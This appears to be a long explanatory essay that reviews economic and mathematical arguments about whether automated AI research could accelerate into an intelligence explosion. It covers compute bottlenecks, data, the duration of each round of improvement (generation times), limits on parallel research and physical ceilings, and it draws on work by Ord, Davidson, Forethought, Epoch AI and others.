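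Two Chinese companies have since disclosed comparable spending figures before selling shares to the public. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put final runs at 12.3 per cent of this spending for Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for MiniMax, compared with 9.6 per cent for OpenAI. Without its video models, MiniMax's figure would be about 12 per cent. A company that follows the leaders might need fewer experiments of its own, which would fit MiniMax's share but not Z.ai's. These are shares of money, and chips sit idle more often during experiments, so spending 90 per cent of the money on experiments buys less than 90 per cent of the calculations.

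These shares don't determine $\sigma$. The gap between Epoch AI's estimate and the one-third assumption would not change Whitfill and Wu's result if it were the same every year, because the slope depends only on changes in the ratio. But the shares do show that experiments are a large cost that extra labour would not remove. They also show that a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could make its final training runs up to ten times as large by taking chips away from experiments, though this would slow research.

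No leading laboratory has had to make that choice yet. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

### Getting more from each chip

Sceptics of the software loop often take their value of $\sigma$ from estimates for other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing is about 0.7, which in the table limits research to less than six times today's pace. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such estimates are a weak guide to AI research.

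These estimates usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could change it by many thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to use whatever is plentiful. People take years to do this, but fast AI might take days or weeks. Finally, the estimates measure the effect of adding more workers, not better ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee.

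Davidson's most important reply is that better algorithms reduce the computing power that research experiments need. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever $\sigma$ is, and the condition for acceleration is again $r > 1$.

This works only if experiments can stay at a fixed level of capability. If a useful experiment has to use, say, 1 per cent of the laboratory's computing power, a fixed stock of chips allows only 100 experiments at a time, however good the algorithms are. Davidson answers that over the past ten years the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI computing power, so the world could run fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence that progress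 doesn't strictly require frontier-sized experiments. But researchers could also run larger experiments every year during that decade, so it doesn't show what would happen to progress if experiments stopped growing.

He also argues that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could shrink experiments, stop hopeless ones early and optimise every piece of code, so he finds a ceiling of 10 times today's pace implausible and even 30 times doubtful. This puts $\sigma$ between about 0.83 and 1. The argument rests on his judgement and on conversations with AI researchers, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

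Davidson concludes that computing power is unlikely to block the loop in its early stages. The table casts some doubt on this, because with a thousand times as much labour, research at $\sigma = 0.83$ is already only a third as fast as at $\sigma = 1$. Davidson himself gives only a 10 to 40 per cent chance that better software alone could have the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

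### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Researchers may also need more chips to benefit from better algorithms they have already found. In the small models that Gundlach and colleagues tested, most individual changes cut the computing needed for training by less than a factor of two. The gains overlapped, so together the changes cut it about 8-fold, rather than the 22-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains.

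The transformer's advantage over the LSTM matters far more, and it grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues extended that trend to the training runs of 2023 and estimated a 352-fold gain. Better balancing of model size against the amount of data added a factor of 3.7, and it also matters more in larger runs. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. In very small runs, the total may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give chips over ten years.

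The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. A modest error in the estimate of how fast the transformer's advantage grows would change them greatly.

An extreme example shows why this matters for the software loop. Suppose capability depends on algorithmic efficiency $A$ and training compute $T$ as

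$$C = T \times \min(A, T)$$

When $A$ and $T$ both equal 1, capability is 1. If both double, capability rises to 4. Doubling the computing power explains a factor of two, and an observer would naturally credit the other factor of two to better algorithms. But if $A$ doubles again while $T$ stays at 2, capability stays at 4, because the smaller of the two quantities hasn't changed. Better algorithms therefore add nothing once computing power stops growing, even though they seemed to account for half the earlier progress.

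The real effect is surely less extreme, but even a partial one could determine whether the loop accelerates. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), which is otherwise optimistic about the loop, considers the possibility that algorithms would improve half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve $r$ and could "very plausibly" stop the loop from accelerating. Chan and colleagues, who call the evidence on computing power mixed, cite central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. Halving these gives 0.6 to 0.95, which would put all three below the threshold.

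One reply is that researchers found algorithms of this kind because computing power was growing. A laboratory that expects to have ten times as many chips in two years looks for methods that will suit them, and has little reason to perfect methods for the number it has now. If its supply stopped growing, it would turn to methods that nobody has explored thoroughly. The public contest to match GPT-2 gives this some support, since participants have cut the training time about 32-fold with no change in the target. Some of that came from faster code instead of better learning, but faster code also gets more out of a fixed stock of chips.

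The biggest discoveries may be like the transformer, and a laboratory without growing computing power may miss them. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. Gundlach and colleagues add that such a method can look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small test. A laboratory could therefore reject a discovery as important as the transformer without knowing it.

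### How much of the progress was data

All of this assumes that researchers have been improving algorithms. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that much of the improvement came from better training data. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025 that has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to data. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from huge numbers of generated exercises in mathematics, programming and general knowledge that resemble the tests used to judge models. Millidge says he is relying on his experience in the field and has no detailed evidence. He proposed training both old and new designs on both old and new data to see where the gains come from.

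Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, trained models on each combination and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computing needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains were largely independent.

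Gundlach and colleagues' results allow for a much smaller contribution from data. This may be partly because they measured how well models predict text, whereas Patel and Han measured how well models answer questions, which depends more on what a model has read. Both experiments were also small. Patel and Han's largest runs used less than a thousandth of the computing in the 2023 runs to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of data matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from nearly everything. They also think that better recipes helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which a small-scale test misses.

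If much of the progress comes from data, automated researchers could speed it up or run into a limit. Filtering text is easy to automate, because a program can try a filter, train a small model and check the score. But most of the collections that Patel and Han tested were selected from the same archive of web pages, and the gains from selecting better parts of a fixed archive are limited.

Cunningham and colleagues mention a more hopeful reading, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, that most algorithmic progress lets models learn as much from less data. If so, data would not become a bottleneck. But this isn't established, and Forethought says it is unclear how much better language models have become at learning from little data.

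### Exercises and answers

Once AI does the research, laboratories will need training material that the internet doesn't contain. They now buy much of it from people. Millidge notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly, as far as he could tell, from AI laboratories. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Other suppliers build training environments, simulated workplaces where a model attempts a task and a program scores the result. Some of these environments are nearly exact copies of well-known websites.

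Millidge sees the need for so much hand-made material as a sign that current AI lacks the core of human learning, and he doubts that covering every skill this way would lead suddenly to superintelligence. Forethought also expects data to cause delays at this stage. Programming examples are plentiful, but there are few records of how good researchers choose what to work on. If training on some research tasks doesn't carry over to others, laboratories may have to build exercises for most of them, perhaps by recording their researchers' screens.

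Data is hardest to produce for tasks without checkable answers. A program can measure in minutes whether new code runs faster, but it may take a large training run to learn whether a new architecture is better. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more with making models cheaper to run than with designing new architectures. Progress might then be very uneven across abilities, and the shortage of data would come from a shortage of computing power, since only large training runs can reliably show which architectures are better.

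### Whether AI can make the missing data

Forethought argues that data shortages might delay the automation of research but would not stop the feedback loop once it was running. It doesn't consider the quantity of data a major concern, because more efficient training achieves the same capability with less computing and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

Data quality is a bigger concern. Laboratories have improved their data by finding or paying for the best human work. To go beyond that level, AI must produce better examples than any it has learned from. It could think about a problem for a long time and then train on the polished answer, or invent exercises that are hard to solve but easy to check. Forethought points out that training on scored exercises already produces some results beyond human level.

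New methods cause another difficulty, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Current AI learned about the transformer from millions of explanations, discussions and programs, as well as the original paper. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it. A few papers written by AI would not be enough, because AI needs far more examples than a person does. AI that had matched human researchers on familiar methods could therefore fall behind them on its own inventions, until it generated a large body of practice material or became able to learn from fewer examples.

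The argument that neither problem stops the acceleration depends on the slowdown being about the same factor at every step. Take a loop with an $r$ of 2, whose first three doublings of efficiency take 12, 8.5 and 6 months. If making data multiplies each of these times by 1.5, they become 18, 13 and 9 months. Progress is slower, but each doubling is still quicker than the one before. If the multiplier instead grew by half with each doubling, the doublings would take 18, 19 and 20 months, and progress would no longer accelerate.

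Forethought gives no measurements to show which pattern is right, but says it would be surprised if data problems made a software explosion take more than twice as long. The data burden could grow, because the longer AI has to think to improve on its own best work, the more computing power each example takes, and in a software loop that power comes from the same fixed chips that run the experiments. The burden could also shrink, because AI that learned as efficiently as people would need much less material, and people show that such learning is possible.

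### Experiments that could separate the cases

Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to improve it. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure how well labour replaces computing power. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed the study of 27 observations as the existing evidence on that question.

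Under the formula behind the first table, doubling a team's staff while keeping its chips constant would speed it up by 41 per cent if $\sigma$ were 1 and by 38 per cent if it were 0.71. No realistic trial could detect such a small difference, although the two values imply very different futures. A useful trial would have to change the ratio of labour to computing enormously for the two values to predict measurably different results.

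A laboratory cannot hire a hundred times as many researchers, but it could give some of its teams a hundredth of their usual computing power. Those teams would progress at about 10 per cent of their normal pace if $\sigma = 1$, and at 4 per cent if $\sigma = 0.71$. The laboratory would need to test their discoveries in large training runs, because improvements that work only in small models would make the teams' progress look faster than it was. It could also include AI agents, to see whether they do better or worse than people when they can run few experiments.

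Answering the data questions requires less cooperation from the laboratories. Patel and Han suggest repeating their comparison in larger training runs to see whether the advantage of better data grows or shrinks with scale. They also propose starting with a small collection of excellent data and either training on it several times or having AI expand it with synthetic examples. If training on the expanded collection produced clearly better models, and kept doing so when AI expanded it again, limited data would be much less likely to stop the loop.

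## How long each round of improvement takes

Even a laboratory with enough chips and data has to wait for each new model before its research can benefit from a better training method, and that wait can matter as much as the size of the gain. If each round makes AI 50 per cent more efficient, AI will be about 26 times as efficient after two years of three-month rounds, but only 1.5 times as efficient after a single two-year round.

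A feedback loop's generation time is how long one trip round the loop takes. The term is also used for population growth, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Toby Ord, of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that generation time largely determines how an intelligence explosion would unfold, and that researchers have neglected it. He gives the example of a microphone picking up sound from a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the howl builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to travel back to the microphone. A smooth curve describes such short steps well enough, but it can mislead when applied to AI improvement, where each round can last months or years.

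### Why fixed rounds rule out a singularity

With $r$ above 1, the research equation reaches infinity at a finite date, as Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* also finds. But the equation assumes that every gain in efficiency adds AI researchers at once. Ord replaces the smooth curve with steps. If $A_n$ is the level of AI after $n$ rounds and $f(A_n)$ is the gain from the next one, then

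$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)$$

If every round takes the same time, only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite however large the gains are. With $f(A) = A^2$, the smooth version of the equation reaches infinity in finite time. The stepped version goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3.3 million. It soon overtakes every exponential but is never infinite.

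The loop with an $r$ of 2 from the earlier worked example shows how much rounds matter. Its first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, and under the smooth equation its efficiency becomes infinite after 41 months. The table shows the total gain in efficiency since full automation if the number of AI researchers instead stays the same during each round and jumps when the next model is ready.

| Time | Immediate feedback | 3-month rounds | 6-month rounds |
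|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 5.8 times | 4.6 times | 3.9 times |
| 36 months | 68 times | 20 times | 12 times |
| 42 months | infinite | 73 times | 28 times |
| 48 months | | 780 times | 88 times |
| 54 months | | 370,000 times | 500 times |

Progress still accelerates with six-month rounds. After month 42, successive rounds multiply efficiency by about 3, 6 and 18. By the end of the fifth year, efficiency doubles every six weeks or so, even though each round still takes six months, because a single round now contains several doublings. In symbols, the doubling time is

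$$D_n = \frac{T_n}{\log_2 (A_n/A_{n-1})}$$

where $T_n$ is the length of round $n$. $D_n$ can shrink towards zero while $T_n$ stays the same, so shrinking doubling times are not a sign that a singularity is coming.

### Solomonoff's four years

For a singularity, the rounds themselves have to get shorter. Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the work of keeping Moore's law going. Each time computers become twice as fast, the AI researchers running on them also work twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in half the time. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the next takes 1 year, then 0.5 and so on, and

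$$2 + 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 4$$

After four years, infinitely many doublings have taken place.

This no longer works if a round has a minimum duration. The next table shows how much faster computers become in Solomonoff's model when each doubling must take at least a given time.

| Shortest possible round | After 4 years | After 5 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 16 times | 64 times | 256 times |
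| 3 months | 32 times | 512 times | 8,192 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 260,000 times | 1 billion times |
| No minimum | infinite | | |

All four cases are identical for the first three and a half years, so nobody could tell them apart using data from that period. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth is exponential at a rate set by that minimum. Computers become 4 times as fast each year with six-month rounds, 16 times with three-month rounds and 4,096 times with one-month rounds.

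Ord acknowledges that Solomonoff's model also leaves out the growing effort behind Moore's law, its physical limits and the time factories need to produce each new generation of chips.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the total time can stay finite even if the rounds shorten more slowly than by half each time, but not if they shorten too slowly. Suppose the first round takes a year. If round $n$ is $n$ times as fast as the first, a million rounds take about 14 years, and the total grows without limit as more rounds follow. If round $n$ is $n^2$ times as fast, all the rounds together take less than 20 months.

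### Ord's theorem

Ord turns this into a general condition. Let $\Delta A_n$ be the gain from round $n$. Then AI reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

For AI to pass every level by a finite date, the generation times must have a finite sum and the gains must add up without bound. Ord calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes fit infinitely many steps into a finite time. If the generation times have no finite sum, only finitely many rounds finish by any given date. If the gains have a finite sum, even infinitely many rounds can't take AI past that sum. When both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a finite date, and their gains take AI past every level.

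A singularity requires both conditions to hold. Gains that halve each round, as in the opening discussion of Good's argument, add up to a finite total even if all the rounds together take a single afternoon. But the gains don't need to grow. If the rounds shorten fast enough, adding one point per round is enough for a singularity, and so is adding $1/n$ points in round $n$.

The theorem is a poor guide to how much AI would improve in any particular year, as one pair of Ord's examples shows. In one loop, round $n$ takes $1/n$ as long as the first round, and each round multiplies $A$ by $2^A$. This loop has no singularity, because its rounds shorten slightly too slowly. In the other loop, round $n$ takes $1/n^{1.01}$ as long as the first and adds only $1/n$ to $A$, but there is a singularity. If $A$ starts at 1 and the first round takes a month in both, $A$ reaches a 620-digit number in just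 over two months in the loop without a singularity. The loop with a singularity takes more than eight years to reach infinity, and a month before the end $A$ has grown by only about 460.

In a smooth equation of the form $dA/dt = cA^x$, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Other smooth equations, such as $dA/dt = A \log A$, allow super-exponential growth without a singularity, but only in a narrow band. Ray Kurzweil, although known for predicting a technological singularity, preferred the $A \log A$ equation because he found it hard to see how infinite knowledge could come from a finite world. The theorem implies that this kind of growth is no longer a special case once rounds have a minimum length. It happens whenever a rise in $A$ brings a more than proportional rise in the gain per round.

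### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero, and he describes the course an explosion might then take. At first, human researchers drive exponential progress at their own speed. As AI takes over more of the research, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs, making growth super-exponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster, at machine speed. Eventually AI runs out of room to improve, and progress slows to a plateau.

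As an invented example, suppose AI becomes twice as efficient in each round of improvement, and a round takes people a year but AI can cut that to a month. Efficiency then goes from doubling each year to growing 4,096-fold a year. If another 30 doublings are possible once rounds take a month, this faster growth lasts about two and a half years.

In the second phase, the growth rate rises quickly at first and then levels off as the rounds approach their minimum length. A super-exponential curve fitted to the early part of this phase will therefore predict far too much growth later on, even before AI reaches any limit on its abilities. This error could affect the simulation of software, chips and economic growth in which Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find a singularity within six years.

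Growth in the machine-speed phase is exponential only if each round improves AI by the same percentage. If each round adds the same fixed amount, growth becomes linear once the rounds stop getting shorter. If the percentage keeps rising, growth stays super-exponential even when the rounds have a fixed length, as in the $r = 2$ table. Ord finds a constant percentage quite plausible but doesn't derive it from data.

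How fast this phase would run is very uncertain. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the theoretical maximum at about 100 times the recent pace. Effective training compute, which combines chips and software, would then double every day or so instead of every three months. They say technical limits or human bottlenecks could keep the real maximum well below that.

### What measurements can establish

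Accelerating AI progress doesn't by itself show whether a singularity is coming. In Ord's example, a measure of intelligence grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after. Someone who knew only the research equation would conclude that a singularity was on the way. But if the pattern continued, the measure would follow $e^{0.05t^2}$, with $t$ in months, which never becomes infinite. It would rise about 1,300-fold in the first year and 3 trillion-fold in two years.

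More generally, he warns that without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Whether AI reaches infinity depends on the whole infinite series of rounds, and measurements cover only a few of them. Weak gains now could give way to much stronger ones, or the rounds could stop shortening next year.

Measuring the elasticity of AI's rate of improvement with respect to its level still provides some evidence. A value above 1 is evidence for an explosion, and a value below 1 is evidence against. Ord would also look at whether the elasticity is rising, and how quickly and how far generation times can fall. But measurements of intelligence are noisy, and near the threshold a small error changes the forecast completely.

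Whether progress is faster than exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown roughly exponentially. But progress that reaches infinity on one of these scales usually does so on the other, since a quantity and its logarithm become infinite at the same time.

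One exception is the average time between failures, which can rise to infinity as a system's error rate falls to zero, while its share of correct answers rises only to 100 per cent. Ord thinks METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete with a given reliability, behaves somewhat like the time between failures. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on one kind of task, but the system might still learn less efficiently than a person.

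His main practical suggestion is that governments consider requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times. Generation times would be easier to check than most measures of intelligence, because a training run has start and end dates.

### How long a round takes today

A round of improvement can take anywhere from seconds to decades, depending on what has to change. The shortest rounds change an agent's scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and instructions. Rounds that involve training the model take longer. These include pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge body of text and other data, and post-training, which then builds particular skills. The slowest entry in the table is replacing extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on today's chips.

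| What has to happen | Duration | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign an agent's scaffolding | seconds | Ord |
| Post-train an existing model | days to months | Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill |
| Train a leading model from scratch, including pretraining | 3 months or more | Chan and colleagues |
| Get a new chip design ready for manufacturing | usually 18 to 24 months | the Huxiu article |
| Put new chip technology into factories and make a stock of chips | many months | Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill |
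| Build a chip factory | years | Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill |
| Develop a successor to EUV lithography | decades | Ord |

Most of these figures are rough estimates. A full round can take longer than the time listed in its row, because researchers have to find the improvement before anyone can train a model or build a factory with it.

The whole process can move more slowly than its shortest round suggests. An agent can redesign its own scaffolding every few seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model inside doesn't change. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect anyone in a hurry to use up the quickest improvements first and then move on to slower ones, so the average round could get longer during an explosion even if every process got faster.

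AI can most easily shorten the parts of each round that consist of thinking and writing code, such as planning experiments, writing training software, and designing and checking chips. OpenAI and Broadcom's Jalapeño chip may be an early example. In a chip factory or a lithography laboratory, better planning can lead to fewer failed attempts, and AI could invent faster building methods. But each attempt still has to happen in the physical world, and engineers can't find out how a new machine prints a wafer until someone builds it.

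Training falls between these cases. It happens entirely on computers, but each step of a training run starts from the result of the step before. Extra chips can make each step process more data, but the steps must still run in order. Faster chips would shorten each step.

Testing can also set a minimum length for each round. To find out whether a new model can manage a three-month project, a laboratory may have to wait until the model has finished one, unless the model works much faster than people do. People also decide how long to test, and a laboratory that dropped human checks such as code review would shorten its rounds but miss more mistakes. Governments could deliberately lengthen the rounds, and Ord's examples of possible restrictions include enforced pauses when AI reaches certain capability levels.

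### Shorter training runs

Laboratories can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training, which is the strongest reason to doubt that training time will hold back the software loop. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how much progress a laboratory would have to give up to do this. In its median case, software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the laboratory also has to halve its training time, which uses up one more doubling of efficiency.

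With retraining, the pace of progress doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. The slowdown is proportionally larger if the loop is very strong. If one doubling of efficiency would otherwise be enough to double the pace, retraining means that two are needed.

This calculation assumes that laboratories gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up. Forethought also built a spreadsheet model in which AI takes over the research suddenly, when software progress is already about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table gives the time from full automation until the model reaches infinity.

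| Doublings of software needed to double its pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

With retraining, the explosion now takes two to three and a half times as long. Forethought concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely if training still takes about 100 days when AI takes over AI research. One that fast would be much more plausible if training runs had already shortened to a month or less, or if post-training brought large gains.

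The spreadsheet trains one model continuously and applies every better algorithm immediately, so no round has a minimum length. This assumption lets the spreadsheet reach infinity despite retraining, which is why its results seem to contradict Ord's theorem. The 20 per cent estimate likewise assumes that training time can keep halving. Forethought acknowledges that retraining could slow an explosion much more if laboratories can't spread the work of training over enough chips. Ord's and Forethought's accounts give much the same forecast until the rounds approach their minimum length.

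Nobody knows how short a round of improvement can get. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training could hold back progress, or how much workarounds could help. A minimum of one week would still allow an enormous acceleration from today's three months. A minimum training time rules out infinitely fast progress, but it probably doesn't rule out the forecasts that most people argue about, such as Davidson and Houlden's estimate of the chance that software could bring three years of progress in one year.

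### How many researchers can work at once

AI could also speed up a round by putting more researchers to work on it. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that more researchers help only if the laboratory can divide the research into different useful tasks, carry them out simultaneously and combine the results. A laboratory gains almost nothing by making the same discovery twice, whereas a factory owner who doubles every input can at least make twice as much. The argument applies to loops that depend on research. The chip-production loop can partly avoid this limit, because robots that only build more robots don't need new ideas.

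He gives the example of trying to make a robot factory more productive. Today's engineers could not double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of them worked on it. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at once, but someone would have to develop it first.

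The exponent $\lambda$ in the research equation accounts for duplicated work but sets no upper limit on the speed of progress. At $\lambda = 0.7$, a thousand times as many researchers make progress 126 times as fast, and a million times as many make it about 16,000 times as fast. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have checked such models only against growth of a few per cent a year, far below what an intelligence explosion would produce.

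Trammell adds "parallelization technology", which means whatever helps people or AI agents to divide up research, coordinate it and put the results together. Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents work on one project, are an example. Useful research effort is then limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for using them together. He distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the usual condition for an explosion still applies.
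- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research can raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

A simplified version shows where the boundaries lie. Suppose the number of researchers that a laboratory can usefully employ at once grows with algorithmic efficiency as $A^p$, while the number it can run grows in proportion to $A$. If $p$ is below 1, the limit on useful researchers eventually takes over, and progress accelerates only if

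$$p \times r > 1$$

When $r$ is 2 and $\lambda$ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 0.71 times as long as the last if $p$ is 1 or more, and 0.84 times as long if $p$ is 0.75. At $p = 0.5$, the doublings stop getting shorter. If $r$ is only 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's central estimate, $p$ has to exceed 0.83 for the doublings to keep getting shorter, so a modest shortfall in coordination would be enough to end the acceleration.

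No one has estimated $p$, and it might be high. Copies of an AI researcher can start with identical knowledge, without years of training, and share code and results instantly. Trammell expects the change from human to machine research to cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together, which would raise the limit without removing it. But identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

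AI can also speed up research by becoming more intelligent, without adding more researchers. Trammell mentions research taste, the skill at the centre of the AI Futures Model, as something that AI could improve much faster than people can. His objection therefore applies most strongly to models that count every improvement in AI as additional researchers working in parallel, and less to a forecast in which a fixed number of researchers choose better experiments.

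He proposes an experiment to measure the limit. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model faster, and compare how far each group gets in a fixed time. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work or spend their time coordinating. The researchers could then improve the coordination software and see how far that point moves. The fixed period matters because progress can also slow when a group has used up the easy improvements. METR's agents levelled off on a similar task, but that result alone doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

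In the paper behind the essay, Trammell also suggests studying the improvements that people have already made to such a training program. If the improvements work independently, researchers could have found them all at the same time. If each helps only once the previous one is in place, even a million AI researchers would probably have had to find them in sequence.

### Ten times as fast without acceleration

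Long rounds and limits on parallel work make a singularity less likely, but Ord stresses that they don't make AI research slow or safe. Suppose AI progress would follow the curve $A(t)$ if people did all the research. AI that made the whole process ten times as fast would produce the curve $A(10t)$. It would also have to make up for the chips and staff that laboratories would otherwise have gained over the years. The curve keeps its shape, so if human researchers would have doubled efficiency every year, AI would double it about every five weeks. The doubling time would never shorten, so growth would stay exponential, but each year would still bring a decade's worth of human-speed progress.

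## How far the gains would extend, and where they would stop

Research at ten times the human pace could last for a few months or for decades, depending on how much room AI has to improve. Its effects would also depend on which abilities improve. An AI that keeps getting better at making training runs cheaper won't necessarily get better at running a hospital. The reach of a feedback loop therefore includes both how high capabilities rise before the loop stalls and how many kinds of ability and parts of the world the gains extend to.

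### Where progress could stop

Discussions of intelligence explosions sometimes assume that progress would end only at perfect reasoning. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord lists six possible ceilings, several of which could be much lower:

- Intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose an unfair game and might be unable to predict chaotic systems.
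- Resources. The solar system has one star and the galaxy has about 200 billion, so an AI that needed a galaxy's worth of energy would have to wait a very long time.
- Hardware. The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- Algorithms. The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than some other kind of program on the same chips.
- Training data. Much of what people know depends on context or is hard to put into words, so AI may lack the material to learn it.
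- The starting system. The first AI in the chain may have limitations that stop the climb early.

A loop stalls at the first limit it reaches, so two intelligence explosions may end at different levels. A company with a different kind of network or better data might get past the point where its rival stalled.

The approach of a ceiling may be hard to notice. Ord's simplest example is the logistic curve, in which a ceiling $K$ gradually slows exponential growth:

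$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\left(1-\frac{A}{K}\right)$$

When $A$ is at a tenth of the ceiling, it still grows at 90 per cent of its original percentage rate. If it started out doubling every month, it would reach half the ceiling about three months later, and would then be growing at half its original rate. Progress can also slow because the system becomes too large or complex to improve easily, and it could then stop well short of the best possible design.

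### How much room is left

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates the room for improvement in software, chip technology and chip production. They describe it as a rough research note, and it leaves out regulation and other human obstacles. The last column of the table converts their figures into doublings.

| Source of improvement | Possible increase in effective compute | Doublings |
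|---|---|---|
| Software | $10^{13}$ times | 43 |
| Chip technology | $10^{6}$ times | 20 |
| Chip production with energy captured on Earth | $10^{5}$ times | 17 |
| Chip production with all the sun's energy | a further $10^{9}$ times | 30 |

The software figure starts from a comparison with the human brain. Davidson and colleagues assume that a lifetime of human learning takes about $10^{24}$ calculations and that training a comparable AI would at first take $10^{29}$. If a calculation on a chip is worth as much as one in a brain, the brain is 100,000 times as efficient, a gap of five powers of ten. Software could also improve on the brain, because people spend little of their time in focused study, and evolution was a blind search that had to work with biological materials. They think these factors leave room for another 4 to 12 powers of ten, which makes 9 to 17 in total, with a midpoint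 of 13.

The top of that range is 100 million times the bottom. The estimate also depends on how much computation it took to train the first AI to match people. If it took only $10^{27}$ calculations, the midpoint would fall from 13 to 11.

For chip technology, the estimate uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. The limit allows about $3 \times 10^{20}$ erasures per joule, and a calculation with 8-bit numbers requires roughly ten erasures, so a chip could perform at most $3 \times 10^{19}$ calculations per joule. Chips in early 2025 performed about $10^{13}$, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement. The present kind of chip can improve only about 200-fold, and the remaining factor of 15,000 would require a kind of chip that nobody has built yet. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go beyond Landauer's limit.

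The chip-production figure is based on energy. When Davidson and colleagues wrote, AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. They suppose that this share could rise 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could supply 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Multiplying the two gives 300,000. Sunlight reaching the Earth carries very roughly 10,000 times as much energy as people use, so supplying 3,000 times as much would mean capturing nearly a third of it. People would object to covering so much of the planet with panels long before production reached this physical limit.

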